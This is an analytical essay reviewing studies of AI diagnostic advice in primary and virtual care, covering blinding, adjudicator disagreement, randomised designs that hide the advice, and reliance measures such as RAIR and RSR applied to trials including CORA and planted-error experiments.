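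Zeltzer and colleagues explain that they could not hide the source because the AI's recommendations were structured and the physicians' were partly free text. *Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults* describes a review that did hide the source. Ten primary care clinicians each examined 80 past visits. For each visit, they saw one list of diagnoses and orders, which came from the treating clinician or one of two models, without knowing which. They marked each item they disagreed with and added anything missing. Reducing everything to a list removes formatting clues, and showing only one list per visit stops reviewers from comparing styles. But the list also leaves out a physician's written reasons for doing something unusual.

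### Disputed grades

In 114 of the 199 disputed visits, the first two adjudicators' grades for the AI, the physician or both were at least two levels apart, even though the adjudicators were experienced physicians reading the same documents about coughs and bladder infections. Zeltzer and colleagues concede that this points to "inherent subjectivity" in the grading. They also report a kappa of 0.756 between adjudicators, which would normally indicate good agreement. But it is based on the final grades, after the adjudicators had discussed the most contentious visits, so it is a poor measure of how well they agreed when working alone.

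Shahriar noted that the researchers did not report how often these discussions ended in consensus or whether they favored the AI or the physicians. He pointed out that visits with three adjudicators supplied over half of the grades. After weighting, these visits make up only about 26% of the results, but the AI and the physician differed in nearly all of them, and visits where they differed determine which one comes out ahead. If 22 of the 114 had been graded "physician better" instead of "AI better," the AI's lead would have disappeared.

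Dinerstein (2025), in *Is the Chatbot Smarter Than Your Doctor?*, attributed the disagreement to medicine itself, where guidelines can be unclear and a decision can depend on one symptom a patient mentions halfway through the appointment. If that is right, better instructions for adjudicators would help only a little. Researchers could still publish the grades from before and after the discussion to show whether the discussion changed the result.

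### Guidelines as the standard of quality

An optimal grade required management that followed guidelines, and K Health had built guideline-based rules into its AI. The scale therefore favored the AI, and the finding that it followed guidelines more closely partly reflects how the researchers defined quality. Dinerstein objected that the grading gave more credit for following guidelines than for tailoring care to the patient. UCSF CODEX also warned that some differences in grades may not reflect what matters to patients, because there is often more than one reasonable approach.

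The adjudicators did judge departures from guidelines in context. For example, they considered a patient's travel plans when a physician had prescribed an antibiotic for a borderline sinus infection. Many of the guidelines also have a sound basis. An antibiotic does nothing against a virus, however well the physician knows the patient. The objection is stronger for tests. If our patient could not get to a laboratory before a long flight, prescribing at once might be the best choice, but the adjudicators would recognize this only if someone had mentioned the flight.

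Data on how patients fared afterwards would have provided a standard that did not depend on opinions about guidelines, but the researchers had none. Nobody knows whether the patients who went without a culture took longer to recover or came back with a resistant infection, and Zeltzer and colleagues acknowledge that the effect on patients is uncertain. Kugler told HCPLive in April 2025 that K Health was planning a randomised trial that would compare physicians working alone with physicians using the AI and would look at patient outcomes.

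### How much better the decisions could have been

Zeltzer and colleagues call their findings a conservative estimate of the AI's potential to improve care. Physicians could easily miss the advice in the interface of the time, and any who read and followed it would have narrowed the gap between their own grades and the AI's. The study's cross-tabulation of grades can be used to put rough limits on that potential.

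If the adjudicators' grades are correct, 77.1% of decisions would have been optimal had physicians copied the AI recommendation in every visit. In another 8.8% of visits, the physician's decision was optimal and the AI's was not, so physicians who always chose the better of the two would have reached about 86%. Physicians who always chose the worse would have fallen to 58.3%, the share of visits in which both were optimal. Physicians' actual decisions were optimal in 67.1% of visits. Advice that is better overall could therefore raise that share by up to about 19 percentage points or lower it by up to about 9, depending on which recommendations physicians accept. Zeltzer told Medical Economics that the study measured the accuracy of the recommendations, not their impact on physicians.

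### Blinded grading of Google's AMIE

Brodeur and colleagues did hide the source from the graders in their study of AMIE, the Google language-model system that interviewed patients before urgent appointments in Boston. For each of the 98 patients, AMIE produced a list of possible diagnoses and a management plan. The researchers took the treating clinicians' diagnoses and plans from the patients' charts. (These clinicians included residents and nurse practitioners as well as senior physicians.)

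AMIE usually listed more diagnoses, which would have identified it, so the researchers cut the longer list in each case to the length of the shorter one. A language model rewrote all the plans in one format, with separate steps for tests, treatment and follow-up, and the team checked 270 outputs by hand to make sure the meaning had not changed. Three internists then graded each case, and the researchers used the median grade.

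The graders found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses (p = 0.6), or in the appropriateness (p = 0.1) and safety (p = 1.0) of the plans. They rated the clinicians' plans as more practical (p = 0.003) and more cost-effective (p = 0.004). A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were none, so a high one does not prove that two things are equal, and with 98 cases the study could have missed a moderate difference. The study of older adults' care addressed this by defining equivalent results in advance as those within one disputed or missing item per visit of each other.

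The blinding was also imperfect. Brodeur and colleagues report that graders correctly guessed the source in 59% of all cases. Because the graders guessed in only 84% of cases, about 70% of their guesses were right, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Something in the content or wording gave AMIE away fairly often. Even so, these graders knew much less about the source than the adjudicators in the Cedars-Sinai study, who always knew it.

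Cutting the lists may have hurt AMIE's grades, because the right diagnosis was often some way down its list and could be removed. But a long list can lead a clinician to investigate unlikely diseases, and cutting the lists hid that drawback from the graders.

### What the Boston clinicians had seen

Before the appointment, the clinicians received AMIE's conversation with the patient, a summary and a list of possible diagnoses. The researchers kept AMIE's management plan for the grading and did not show it to the clinicians.

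For diagnoses, the study compared AMIE with clinicians who could use AMIE's list. A clinician who had overlooked a possible diagnosis could take it from the list, and the graders would credit the clinician. The similar grades therefore don't show that AMIE is as good as clinicians working without it. They don't show that AMIE is worse either, because the clinicians also had the patient's record and could examine the patient, while AMIE had only the chat.

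The clinicians' plans are more independent of AMIE's, because clinicians never saw AMIE's plans and could not copy them. But AMIE's questions and diagnoses may still have influenced their decisions, and patients who asked AMIE about next steps could hear some suggestions during the chat. Clinicians who had reviewed the material completed 44 surveys. They reported that the chat had definitely or probably changed what they did in 57% of these surveys, and that it had not in 18%. These are clinicians' own impressions, and they do not show whether the changes were improvements.

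In *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*, Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) argue that the clinicians' advantage on cost and practicality was to be expected because AMIE could not see patients' records or examine them. A system with less information has reason to order more tests. But the higher costs may not be limited to AMIE. In *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs*, Xi (2026) reports that across 200 cases, the tests and referrals that language models recommended cost 3.2 times as much as those physicians recommended.

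The Cedars-Sinai scale had no separate grade for cost or practicality. Adjudicators could penalize a needless test or emergency referral, but two plans that followed guidelines could receive the same top grade even if one was far more expensive. An AI that recommends many tests will tend to do well on such a scale. Grading cost and practicality separately, as the Boston study did, would make such studies more informative.

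### The physicians who watched AMIE's conversations

One of seven internists also watched each of the 100 conversations in the Boston study live, over a video call in which the patient shared their screen. The internists had to stop a chat if someone seemed at immediate risk of harm, if the AI was causing significant distress, if they saw a potential for clinical harm, or if the patient asked, but they never needed to.

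Supervisors still spoke up three times: to rule out a possible emergency, to clarify when the patient should seek emergency care, and to correct AMIE's statement that a past operation was upcoming. After every chat, they also talked to the patient and were supposed to correct any errors they had noticed. The supervisors, who were physicians, could therefore have cleared up misunderstandings before patients saw the clinician.

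The researchers also excluded pregnant patients, patients with mental health complaints and anyone who needed emergency care. The results provide little evidence of how AMIE would handle an emergency, or how safe it would be without a supervisor. Supervising every chat live would take a physician's time in addition to the visit, which would defeat much of the purpose of an automated interview.

Every patient in the study talked to AMIE, so there was no comparison group of ordinary appointments. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam acknowledge that the study therefore cannot measure how much AMIE improves on usual practice. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* announces a larger study with the US healthcare provider Included Health, designed to make that comparison.

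## Testing whether the advice changed the decision

The Cedars-Sinai adjudicators and the Boston graders judged whose plan was better. To learn whether the AI changed the physician's plan, researchers also need to know what the physician would have decided without the advice. Nobody can observe that in a visit where the physician saw it, but a comparison of many visits can estimate it. If chance determines whether the physician can see the advice, the two sets of visits should be alike in every other respect. The influence of the advice is then the difference between two agreement rates:

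influence = match rate when the advice is visible − match rate when the advice is hidden

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) describes the same comparison for judges, who receive an algorithm's recommendation only in randomly chosen cases. It assumes that the recommendation can affect the outcome only through the judge's decision, so the arrested person must not know whether the judge received one. In a virtual clinic, the patient likewise should not know whether the physician can see the advice.

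Influence is the net effect of seeing the advice on how often physicians choose what it recommends. If seeing the advice leads them to adopt it in 20 visits out of 100 and to decide against it in 5, influence is 15 percentage points. Influence also includes cases where physicians use their own judgment rather than defer to the advice. For example, the suggestion of a urine culture might remind the physician of our patient's two earlier infections, and the physician might order the culture for that reason.

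### Three clinics with the same agreement rate

The Cedars-Sinai study reports only the first of the two rates, 56.8%. The invented clinics below all have that rate, but the advice influences decisions differently in each.

| Invented clinic | Match if hidden | Match if visible | Influence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physicians never read the advice | 56.8% | 56.8% | 0 points |
| Most physicians lean on the advice | 30.0% | 56.8% | 26.8 points |
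| Three of 18 physicians copy it every time | 48.2% | 56.8% | 8.6 points |

In the third clinic, 18 physicians (the same number whose visits the Cedars-Sinai adjudicators graded) see equal numbers of patients, and each would match the AI in 48.2% of visits without seeing its advice. When the advice is visible, 15 of them still match it at that rate, while the other three match it in every visit. A manager who looked only at the clinic's overall rate would not notice that three physicians had stopped checking the AI's work. A manager who looked at each physician's rate would suspect it, although a physician with an easy mix of patients can also match the AI unusually often.

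### When the AI and the physician are both wrong

If physicians were copying the AI, they should make worse decisions when its advice is bad. Zeltzer and colleagues did not test this, but their cross-tabulation of grades allows a rough calculation.

| Grade of the AI recommendation | Share of all visits | Physician's decision also inadequate or harmful | Physician's error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
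| Inadequate or potentially harmful | 13.7% | 5.4% | 39% (5.4 / 13.7) |
| Optimal or reasonable | 86.1% | 15.2% | 18% (15.2 / 86.1) |

The physician and the AI were both wrong in 5.4% of visits, or about 25. If their mistakes had been independent, both would have been wrong in about 2.8% of visits, or 13. Physicians were therefore about twice as likely to make a poor decision when the AI's advice was poor as they were overall.

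Physicians could decide poorly more often when the AI is wrong because they defer to it, or because some visits are hard for both. Suppose that physicians in a hypothetical clinic never see the advice, and a quarter of the visits are hard. The AI gives poor advice in 40% of the hard visits and 5% of the others, while physicians decide poorly in 50% of the hard visits and 11% of the others. Within each group, the physicians' mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. These physicians would still decide poorly in 39% of the visits where the AI was wrong and 18% of those where it was right, the same as in the real data.

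The grading could also have contributed, because each adjudicator graded both the AI and the physician, and a strict adjudicator would tend to mark both down. In some of the 25 visits, the AI and the physician may have made different mistakes, which copying would not explain. The table is consistent with physicians deferring to the AI often or not at all.

### Running the AI unseen

A better test is to run the AI in every visit but show physicians its advice in only some of them. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) did this with 13 family physicians in Madrid. Each physician held 20 spoken consultations online, 260 in total. The language model GPT-4o played the patients, and the researchers deliberately chose difficult cases.

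A separate assistant made by Medsys AI, a company listed among the authors' affiliations, listened to each conversation and suggested possible diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to consider. Physicians saw these suggestions in 140 randomly chosen consultations but not in the other 120, where the assistant ran in the background. Physicians then submitted up to three diagnoses, and three adjudicators judged them without knowing whether the physician had seen the suggestions.

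Cusacovich and colleagues counted a match when the physician's first diagnosis agreed with one that the AI had rated highly likely. Their counts give the following rates:

| AI's suggestion | Match when hidden | Match when visible | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 47 of 73 (64.4%) | 73 of 89 (82.0%) | 17.6 points |
| Wrong | 19 of 47 (40.4%) | 29 of 51 (56.9%) | 16.4 points |
| Any | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 102 of 140 (72.9%) | 17.9 points |

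(The overall difference is larger than the other two because the AI happened to be right slightly more often when physicians could see it.)

The overall difference of 17.9 points is good evidence that the advice changed decisions in this simulation. A rough 95% confidence interval is 6 to 29 points. The correct interval should be somewhat different because each physician contributed many consultations. But about three-quarters of the agreement in the visible group (55.0 / 72.9) would probably have occurred without the advice.

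When the AI's diagnosis was wrong, physicians gave the same diagnosis in 56.9% of cases when they saw it and in 40.4% when it was hidden, presumably because the symptoms that led the AI to the wrong diagnosis also misled them. Only the 16.4-point difference, not the full 56.9%, could therefore be due to seeing the advice. That difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09), so the study doesn't establish whether wrong advice influenced physicians at all. The estimate is about as large as the one for correct advice, which would be worrying if a bigger study confirmed it.

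After adjustment for differences between physicians and cases, the physicians included the correct diagnosis among their three in 74.6% of consultations with visible AI advice and 62.3% without it, a gain of 12.3 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6). There was weaker evidence that the advice improved the diagnosis they put first, which was correct in 57.0% of consultations with advice and 47.8% without it (p = 0.08). A physician can improve a list of three by adding the AI's suggestion at the bottom, without changing their mind about the most likely diagnosis.

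On the easiest quarter of the cases, however, accuracy was 7.7 points lower with the AI (0.6 to 16.3 points lower), while on the hardest quarter it was 43.9 points higher. This could matter in urgent care, where many complaints are routine. But the researchers counted a case as easy if physicians without the AI had usually got it right, and they had only about three such attempts per case (120 consultations across 40 cases). A case could therefore count as easy because all three physicians were lucky, which would make the physicians with the AI look worse by comparison. Bad luck could likewise make a case count as hard and the physicians with the AI look better. Cusacovich and colleagues acknowledge this problem and treat the result as exploratory.

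Two other features of the simulation limit how well its results apply to a real clinic. Physicians in both groups had to work without reference books, websites or colleagues, so the AI may help less in ordinary practice, where these are available. The display also suggested questions, and the AI based its diagnoses on the conversation that followed, so some of the extra agreement may have come from the physician and the AI using the same additional answers. Cedars-Sinai Connect would not have this second problem because its AI recommendation is fixed before the call.

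### What the same test would take in a real clinic

To run this test, a clinic would first have to choose between hiding the advice in some visits and hiding it from some physicians. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) classifies trials by this choice and by whether they measured how the effect changes as people see more of the algorithm's output.

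Hiding the advice in randomly chosen visits lets researchers compare each physician's decisions with and without it. But physicians learn from the advice they see. One who sees the AI recommend a urine culture on Monday may order one on Tuesday, even when the advice is hidden. This makes the two groups of visits more alike, so the trial underestimates the advice's influence.

This kind of learning does seem to happen. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied clinics in Nairobi where half of the clinicians, chosen at random, received alerts about possible errors, while the AI ran unseen for the rest. Among clinicians who received the alerts, the share of visits that triggered a serious alert in the first place fell from 45% to 35% during the study.

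Assigning each physician to one group avoids this contamination but requires many physicians. With 18 physicians, each group would have nine, and one physician who always copied the AI's advice could noticeably shift the result.

The number of visits is less of an obstacle, at least for measuring overall influence. A trial would need about 770 visits to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in agreement from 50% to 60%. Cedars-Sinai Connect had 461 eligible visits in 33 days, so a trial there could finish in under two months. Detecting a 5-point rise would take about 3,100 visits, or seven months. The influence of bad advice is harder to measure because fewer visits involve it. If the AI's advice is inadequate or worse in 13.7% of visits, as the adjudicators judged, detecting a 10-point rise in agreement with bad advice would take about 5,600 visits, or roughly a year. These estimates treat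 every visit as independent, and a real trial would need more visits to allow for physicians' individual habits.

Comparing the months before and after a launch is much easier, but it is a poor substitute. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence in Quality Assessment* reports that auditors' pass rates for mental health services shifted after they began to see an AI's output. The paper notes that changes in documentation, clinical practice, the mix of cases or the auditors' instructions could also have shifted the rates, and it recommends a randomised design with delayed or hidden AI output. In an urgent care clinic, the start of flu season could similarly change physicians' decisions.

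### Asking the physician twice

Researchers can also have physicians decide without the AI, show them its advice, and let them change their answer. Comparing the two answers shows directly whether each decision changed, and it separates people who switched to the AI's answer from those who already agreed with it. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) makes this point about an image-labelling experiment. Researchers can also use the two answers to calculate relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR), which treat switches differently depending on whether the physician or the AI was right at first.

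In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) asked 50 US physicians to watch a video of an actor playing a patient with possible heart trouble. The patient, who had retired at 65 a few years earlier, had felt strangely tired and short of breath after a walk but now felt fine. The physicians also saw the patient's electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. They then answered four multiple-choice questions about risk, urgency and treatment.

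After answering each of the first two questions, the physicians read a response the researchers had already obtained from GPT-4. For the last two, they could question the chatbot themselves. Average scores rose from 47% to 65% among physicians who saw a white man play the patient, and from 63% to 80% among those who saw a Black woman. Much of the improvement came on the first question. Initially, only 12% chose to give a full dose of aspirin and send the patient to an emergency department, while 62% chose an urgent stress test within two or three days and 26% chose a return visit in a week.

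These physicians clearly changed their minds, mostly for the better. But the trial randomised only the patient's race and sex, and every physician received the AI's advice before reconsidering their answers. Being asked to answer again can itself make physicians suspect a mistake, and they might notice something on a second look at the ECG that they missed on the first. The rise of about 18 points therefore combines the effect of the advice with the effect of reconsidering. A second group that reconsidered without advice would have separated the two.

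The physicians also had reasons to give the AI more attention than they might at work. Goh and colleagues had told them that the study was about how AI might influence clinical decisions, and a researcher watched them over a video call. GPT-4 could not read images at the time, so the researchers described the ECG to it in words, including a subtle abnormality that some physicians had apparently overlooked. Goh and colleagues doubt that this advantage explains the improvement, because the patient's overall risk category would have been the same without the abnormality.

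The result also depended on what the AI recommended. When the researchers tried the same case on versions of ChatGPT available in May 2024, it sometimes recommended the stress test, the wrong answer that most physicians had already chosen. Few of those physicians would have had a reason to switch after getting that advice, so the study might have found little influence. But the advice could still have done harm by making them more confident in a mistake, and counting changed answers would not measure that.

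Finally, having physicians commit to an answer before seeing the advice changes how they work. At Cedars-Sinai Connect, the advice is available before the physician has decided anything. People who have already given an answer may defend it, or may think harder about why the AI disagrees, so how often physicians switch answers in such an experiment may not reflect how much the advice influences them in a clinic.

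### When averages hide the influence

In the invented clinic, three physicians copied the advice and most of the staff ignored it. In *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology*, Niraula, Cuneo and colleagues (2025) found that AI advice also influenced real clinicians unevenly. They asked cancer specialists and trainees to choose radiation doses for past patients, first alone and then with an AI's recommendation. Nine clinicians each reviewed eight lung cancer patients, and eight clinicians each reviewed nine liver cancer patients.

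Most of the statistical tests on groups of decisions found no significant difference between the doses chosen with and without the AI, even though clinicians changed their dose in 57% of the lung decisions and 47% of the liver decisions. Some raised the dose and others lowered it, so the average barely moved. Two of the nine lung clinicians never changed a dose, while at least one changed all eight.

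This study also lacked a group that reconsidered without the AI, so some of the changes may have had other causes. Niraula and colleagues point out that clinicians who started further from the AI's dose tended to move further in its direction. This suggests that the advice had an effect, but some of the pattern would appear even if the second answers were partly random. A clinician whose first dose was unusually high would tend to choose a lower one the second time, and the AI's dose would usually be lower too.

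### Notes that look the same

A study can therefore fail to find influence because of the test it used, and one large randomised trial has this problem. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, assigned 2,069 patients at two hospitals in western China either to talk to a chatbot called PreA before seeing a specialist or to see the specialist as usual. PreA took the patient's history and wrote a report with possible diagnoses and suggested tests. Specialists spent an average of 15 seconds on the report. Their consultations lasted 3.14 minutes when patients had used PreA on their own, compared with 4.41 minutes in the usual-care group.

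The researchers tested whether specialists were copying the AI's conclusions, using 576 notes from visits with PreA and 300 from visits without it. They trained a program on two-thirds of the notes to tell the two kinds apart, then tested it on the rest. The program did no better than chance. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its "PreA" labels that were right with the share of PreA notes it found, was 0.57 (p = 0.81). Labelling the notes by coin toss would also score about 0.57, because roughly two-thirds of them came from PreA visits.

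Tao and colleagues call this "compelling evidence against the direct adoption of LLM-generated content." It is good evidence that specialists did not paste the chatbot's text into their notes, though the researchers had already made pasting difficult by showing the report on the patient's phone. It is much weaker evidence that the advice left their decisions unchanged. The program looked for features that distinguished PreA notes as a group, but advice affects different decisions in different ways. One specialist might add a thyroid test because of PreA, and another might drop a diagnosis of asthma. Across 24 medical disciplines, such changes need not have any feature in common.

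In separate comparisons of diagnoses, tests and treatments, the trial's researchers found no significant difference in how many of each the specialists recorded. But these counts can miss a changed decision. If our patient's physician had replaced "bladder infection" with "kidney infection" because of an AI's advice, the number of diagnoses would still be one.

Other results from the same trial suggest that the reports did matter. Of the 111 specialists, 72 said PreA was useful for their clinical decisions, and 63 of those named its diagnostic suggestions among its most valuable features. PreA's diagnoses agreed with the specialist's note in 66.7% of the visits the researchers checked. They clearly disagreed in fewer than 6%, and in the rest the specialist had left the diagnosis blank. So when specialists wrote down a diagnosis, it agreed with PreA's more than 90% of the time.

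We don't know how much of that agreement was due to PreA, because patients in the usual-care group never talked to the chatbot, so there were no reports to compare with their notes. The researchers could have measured PreA's influence by having every patient talk to it and withholding half of the reports from the specialists.

### What a record of viewing adds

Physicians at Cedars-Sinai Connect had to scroll down to see the AI recommendations, so a timestamped record of their screens would have shown whether the advice appeared and whether it did so before or after they placed their orders. Physicians who saw it only after ordering could not have been following it.

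But a log cannot show what the physician read or thought. In the Nairobi clinics, clinicians had to acknowledge the most serious alerts, which appeared as pop-ups, before continuing. Even so, Korom and colleagues note that an unresolved alert could mean the clinician had not seen it, had not read it, or had decided not to act on it.

Logs can also mislead if researchers simply compare visits in which physicians opened the advice with visits in which they did not, because physicians may look for help mainly when they are unsure. Suppose a clinic has 300 easy visits and 100 hard ones, with the following (invented) results:

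| | Advice opened | Match | Advice not opened | Match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy visits | 30 | 70% | 270 | 70% |
| Hard visits | 80 | 45% | 20 | 30% |
| All visits | 110 | 52% | 290 | 67% |

Here, opening the advice makes no difference to agreement in easy visits and raises it by 15 points in hard ones. In the totals, however, opening the advice appears to lower agreement.

A log is most useful in combination with random display. If the advice can affect only physicians who open it, then:

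influence among physicians who open the advice = overall influence / share of visits in which they open it

If making the advice available raises agreement by 6 points and physicians open it in 30% of visits, it raises agreement in those visits by 6 / 0.30 = 20 points. This figure would help a clinic decide what to fix. The overall influence could be small because few physicians see the advice, in which case moving it up the screen would have a large effect, or because most of them read it but don't change their decisions.

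### Six studies of AI in teleconsultation

Very few studies have tested this in virtual care. Of the six studies in the review by Ba Srada and colleagues, only two randomly assigned clinicians to work with or without AI advice, and neither involved real patients. In one, 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those with conventional resources, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The other tested 121 clinicians on strep throat screening by telehealth, using AI advice that the researchers had designed to always be correct. The AI improved the clinicians' predictions. However, when the AI's prediction was negative, they asked for a confirmatory test in 45% to 51% of cases, compared with 30% when they used a familiar scoring rule.

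Ba Srada and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as low for diagnostic performance and very low for referrals, testing and clinicians' confidence. Their review is itself limited because a single reviewer selected the studies, extracted the data and judged the risk of bias, and checked the work only by repeating it. One passage also misreports the Cedars-Sinai results, presenting the share of AI recommendations graded optimal as the share of cases in which the AI was "the best."

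The review recommends that future studies separately record the AI recommendation, the clinician's decision without it, the clinician's decision after seeing it, and an independently established diagnosis. It also mentions a registered randomized trial in El Salvador that will compare telemedicine with and without AI and include diagnostic accuracy as an outcome. If the AI also runs in the comparison group with its advice hidden from physicians, the trial could measure how much the advice changes physicians' decisions as well as whether their diagnoses improve.

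## Measuring how often physicians follow wrong advice

Average accuracy can hide over-reliance, as Skitka's cockpit experiment showed, because it combines corrected mistakes with new ones. Suppose two clinics each handle 100 visits. At each clinic, the physician's first decision is wrong and the AI recommendation is right in 25 visits, while the physician is right and the AI is wrong in 12.

| Invented clinic | Mistakes corrected | Right decisions abandoned | Net gain |
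| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physicians check the advice | 13 of 25 | 1 of 12 | 12 visits |
| Physicians accept nearly all of it | 22 of 25 | 10 of 12 | 12 visits |

Both clinics would report that accuracy rose by 12 percentage points. But a software update could double the number of visits in which only the AI was wrong. If physicians still followed advice at the same rates, the gain would fall to 11 points at the clinic where they check the advice and to 2 points at the clinic where they accept nearly all of it.

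### Two rates and a formula

To tell these clinics apart, researchers record each decision before and after the physician sees the advice, and establish the right answer independently. They can then calculate relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR):

RAIR = cases where the physician switched to the AI's right answer / all cases where the physician was first wrong and the AI right

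RSR = cases where the physician kept the right answer / all cases where the physician was first right and the AI wrong

Suppose our patient's physician plans to prescribe a safe antibiotic, but the AI recommends a sulfa drug the patient is allergic to. Keeping the safe drug raises RSR. RAIR would rise if the physician had planned to skip the urine culture but ordered it after the AI recommended it.

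The physicians who check the advice have a RAIR of 52% and an RSR of 92%. Those who accept nearly everything have a RAIR of 88% and an RSR of 17%. Physicians could reach a RAIR of 100% by copying all of the advice, or an RSR of 100% by ignoring all of it, so a study has to report both rates. The most direct measure of over-reliance is 1 − RSR, the share of right decisions that physicians abandon when the AI is wrong.

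The two rates also give the net effect of the advice on accuracy:

net effect = (share of cases with physician wrong and AI right × RAIR) − (share of cases with physician right and AI wrong × (1 − RSR))

The formula assumes that accuracy changes only in cases where either the physician or the AI, but not both, was right at first. This is nearly true in practice.

### The CORA study

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured both rates in 46 physicians working in dermatology in 21 countries. Their system, CORA, is a language model that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook and shows the passages it based its answer on. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. They first chose an answer alone. Then they saw CORA's answer and the passages, judged whether each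 passage supported that answer, and kept or changed their own.

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The table shows what happened to the first answers. (Some of the numbers come from subtracting the published counts from the totals.)

| | CORA right | CORA wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physician first right | 473 decisions, 6 abandoned | 48 decisions, 17 abandoned |
| Physician first wrong | 171 decisions, 110 corrected | 44 decisions, none corrected |

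RAIR was 110 / 171 = 64.3%, and RSR was 31 / 48 = 64.6%. When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, the physician switched away from the right answer about a third of the time. With only 48 such decisions, the 95% confidence interval for RSR is 51.0% to 78.4%. The 48 decisions also average about one per physician, which is too few to tell whether a few physicians did most of the switching.

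The formula gives:

(171 / 736 × 64.3%) − (48 / 736 × 35.4%) = 14.9 − 2.3 = 12.6 percentage points

The actual rise was 11.8 points. The difference comes from six decisions. Chanda and colleagues count 23 cases in which a physician changed a right answer to a wrong one, but CORA had given a wrong answer in only 17 of them. In the other six, the physicians must have changed a right answer that CORA had confirmed. They weren't following wrong advice, so their errors don't belong in RSR. Perhaps unconvincing passages made them doubt the answer, or they clicked on the wrong option.

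CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%). A physician who copied every answer would therefore have been expected to score higher than these physicians did, but would have had an RSR of zero. Ranking these physicians by their accuracy with the AI would have put those who never checked its answers near the top.

Chanda and colleagues argue that the physicians were not deferring blindly, since blind deference would have produced a high RAIR and an RSR close to zero. That seems right, but it doesn't show that the physicians could tell good advice from bad. People who know an answer tend to hold it more firmly than people who are guessing, so physicians who had been right might have resisted CORA more often without judging its answer.

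As in several earlier studies, no comparison group reconsidered its answers without the AI. Reconsidering alone may have done little, since physicians corrected none of the 44 mistakes they made on questions CORA also got wrong. But those questions were probably harder than average, and CORA's wrong answer may have discouraged physicians from looking further. Neither RAIR nor RSR would count that kind of harm, because both exclude cases where the physician and the AI were wrong from the start.

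### When a citation seems to support the wrong answer

Whether the physicians resisted wrong advice depended heavily on whether they thought the passages supported it. They kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 decisions (92.0%) when they judged that none of the passages supported CORA's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 (34.8%) when they judged that at least one did. They had judged at least one passage supportive in 15 of the 17 decisions where they abandoned a right answer.

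A passage can be accurate and on topic without supporting the answer. If an AI recommended the sulfa drug for our patient and cited a guideline that lists it as a treatment for bladder infections, the guideline would be correct but wouldn't cover her allergy.

It is usually sensible to trust an answer more when a citation seems to support it. Among the questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right on 92.9% of those where a majority found a supporting passage and on 65.8% of the rest. Physicians also switched to CORA's right answer in 76.9% of decisions when they found a passage supportive, compared with 34.0% when they did not. But relying on apparent support does not protect physicians when a plausible passage accompanies a wrong answer.

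These differences may not be causal. The physicians judged the support themselves, after seeing CORA's answer, and those already inclined to switch may have rated the passage more generously. Some questions may also have been confusing enough to make both the wrong answer and the passage seem convincing. Chanda and colleagues told physicians to rate each passage regardless of whether they believed the answer, but that instruction doesn't rule out either explanation.

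The study also had no group that saw CORA's answers without citations, so it can't show whether citations make over-reliance worse overall. To test this, Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that pairs right and wrong answers with passages that support them, contradict them, or merely share their topic, or with no passages.

### Wrong advice compared with right advice, or with none

CORA produced few errors, and none were planted. Other researchers deliberately add errors to the advice so that they have enough to study. The result then depends on which group they compare with the physicians who received faulty advice.

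Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, compared wrong advice with right advice. They gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training that covered what language models can do and how to evaluate their output critically. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, received ChatGPT-4o recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Physicians could consult or ignore the recommendations, and about 70% in each group consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

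Graders who did not know which group a physician was in scored the reasoning. The average was 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with the faulty set, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The score for the diagnosis that physicians put first fell by 18.3 points. (That score gives half marks for a reasonable alternative, according to the registry entry on MedPath, so it isn't simply the percentage of right diagnoses.)

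The 14-point loss is an average over all six cases, including the three with sound advice. If the planted errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the average loss in those cases was about 28 points. If they also affected only the 70% who consulted the advice, that group's average loss in those cases was about 40 points.

But some of this loss comes from missing out on good advice, which probably raised the comparison group's scores. Physicians given the planted errors would have scored lower even if they had all spotted and ignored them. The trial shows that the quality of the advice matters a great deal and that 20 hours of training did not make physicians immune to bad advice. It doesn't show how often they gave up a correct diagnosis. It also doesn't show that the training was useless, because there was no untrained group, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation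 or erosion*. A later trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, again planted errors in three of six cases and found that cues about the advice's accuracy raised scores by 7.6 points.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) also compared wrong advice with right advice. In this experiment, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. The suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40. Radiologists graded about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, and between 20% and 46%, depending on their experience, when it was wrong.

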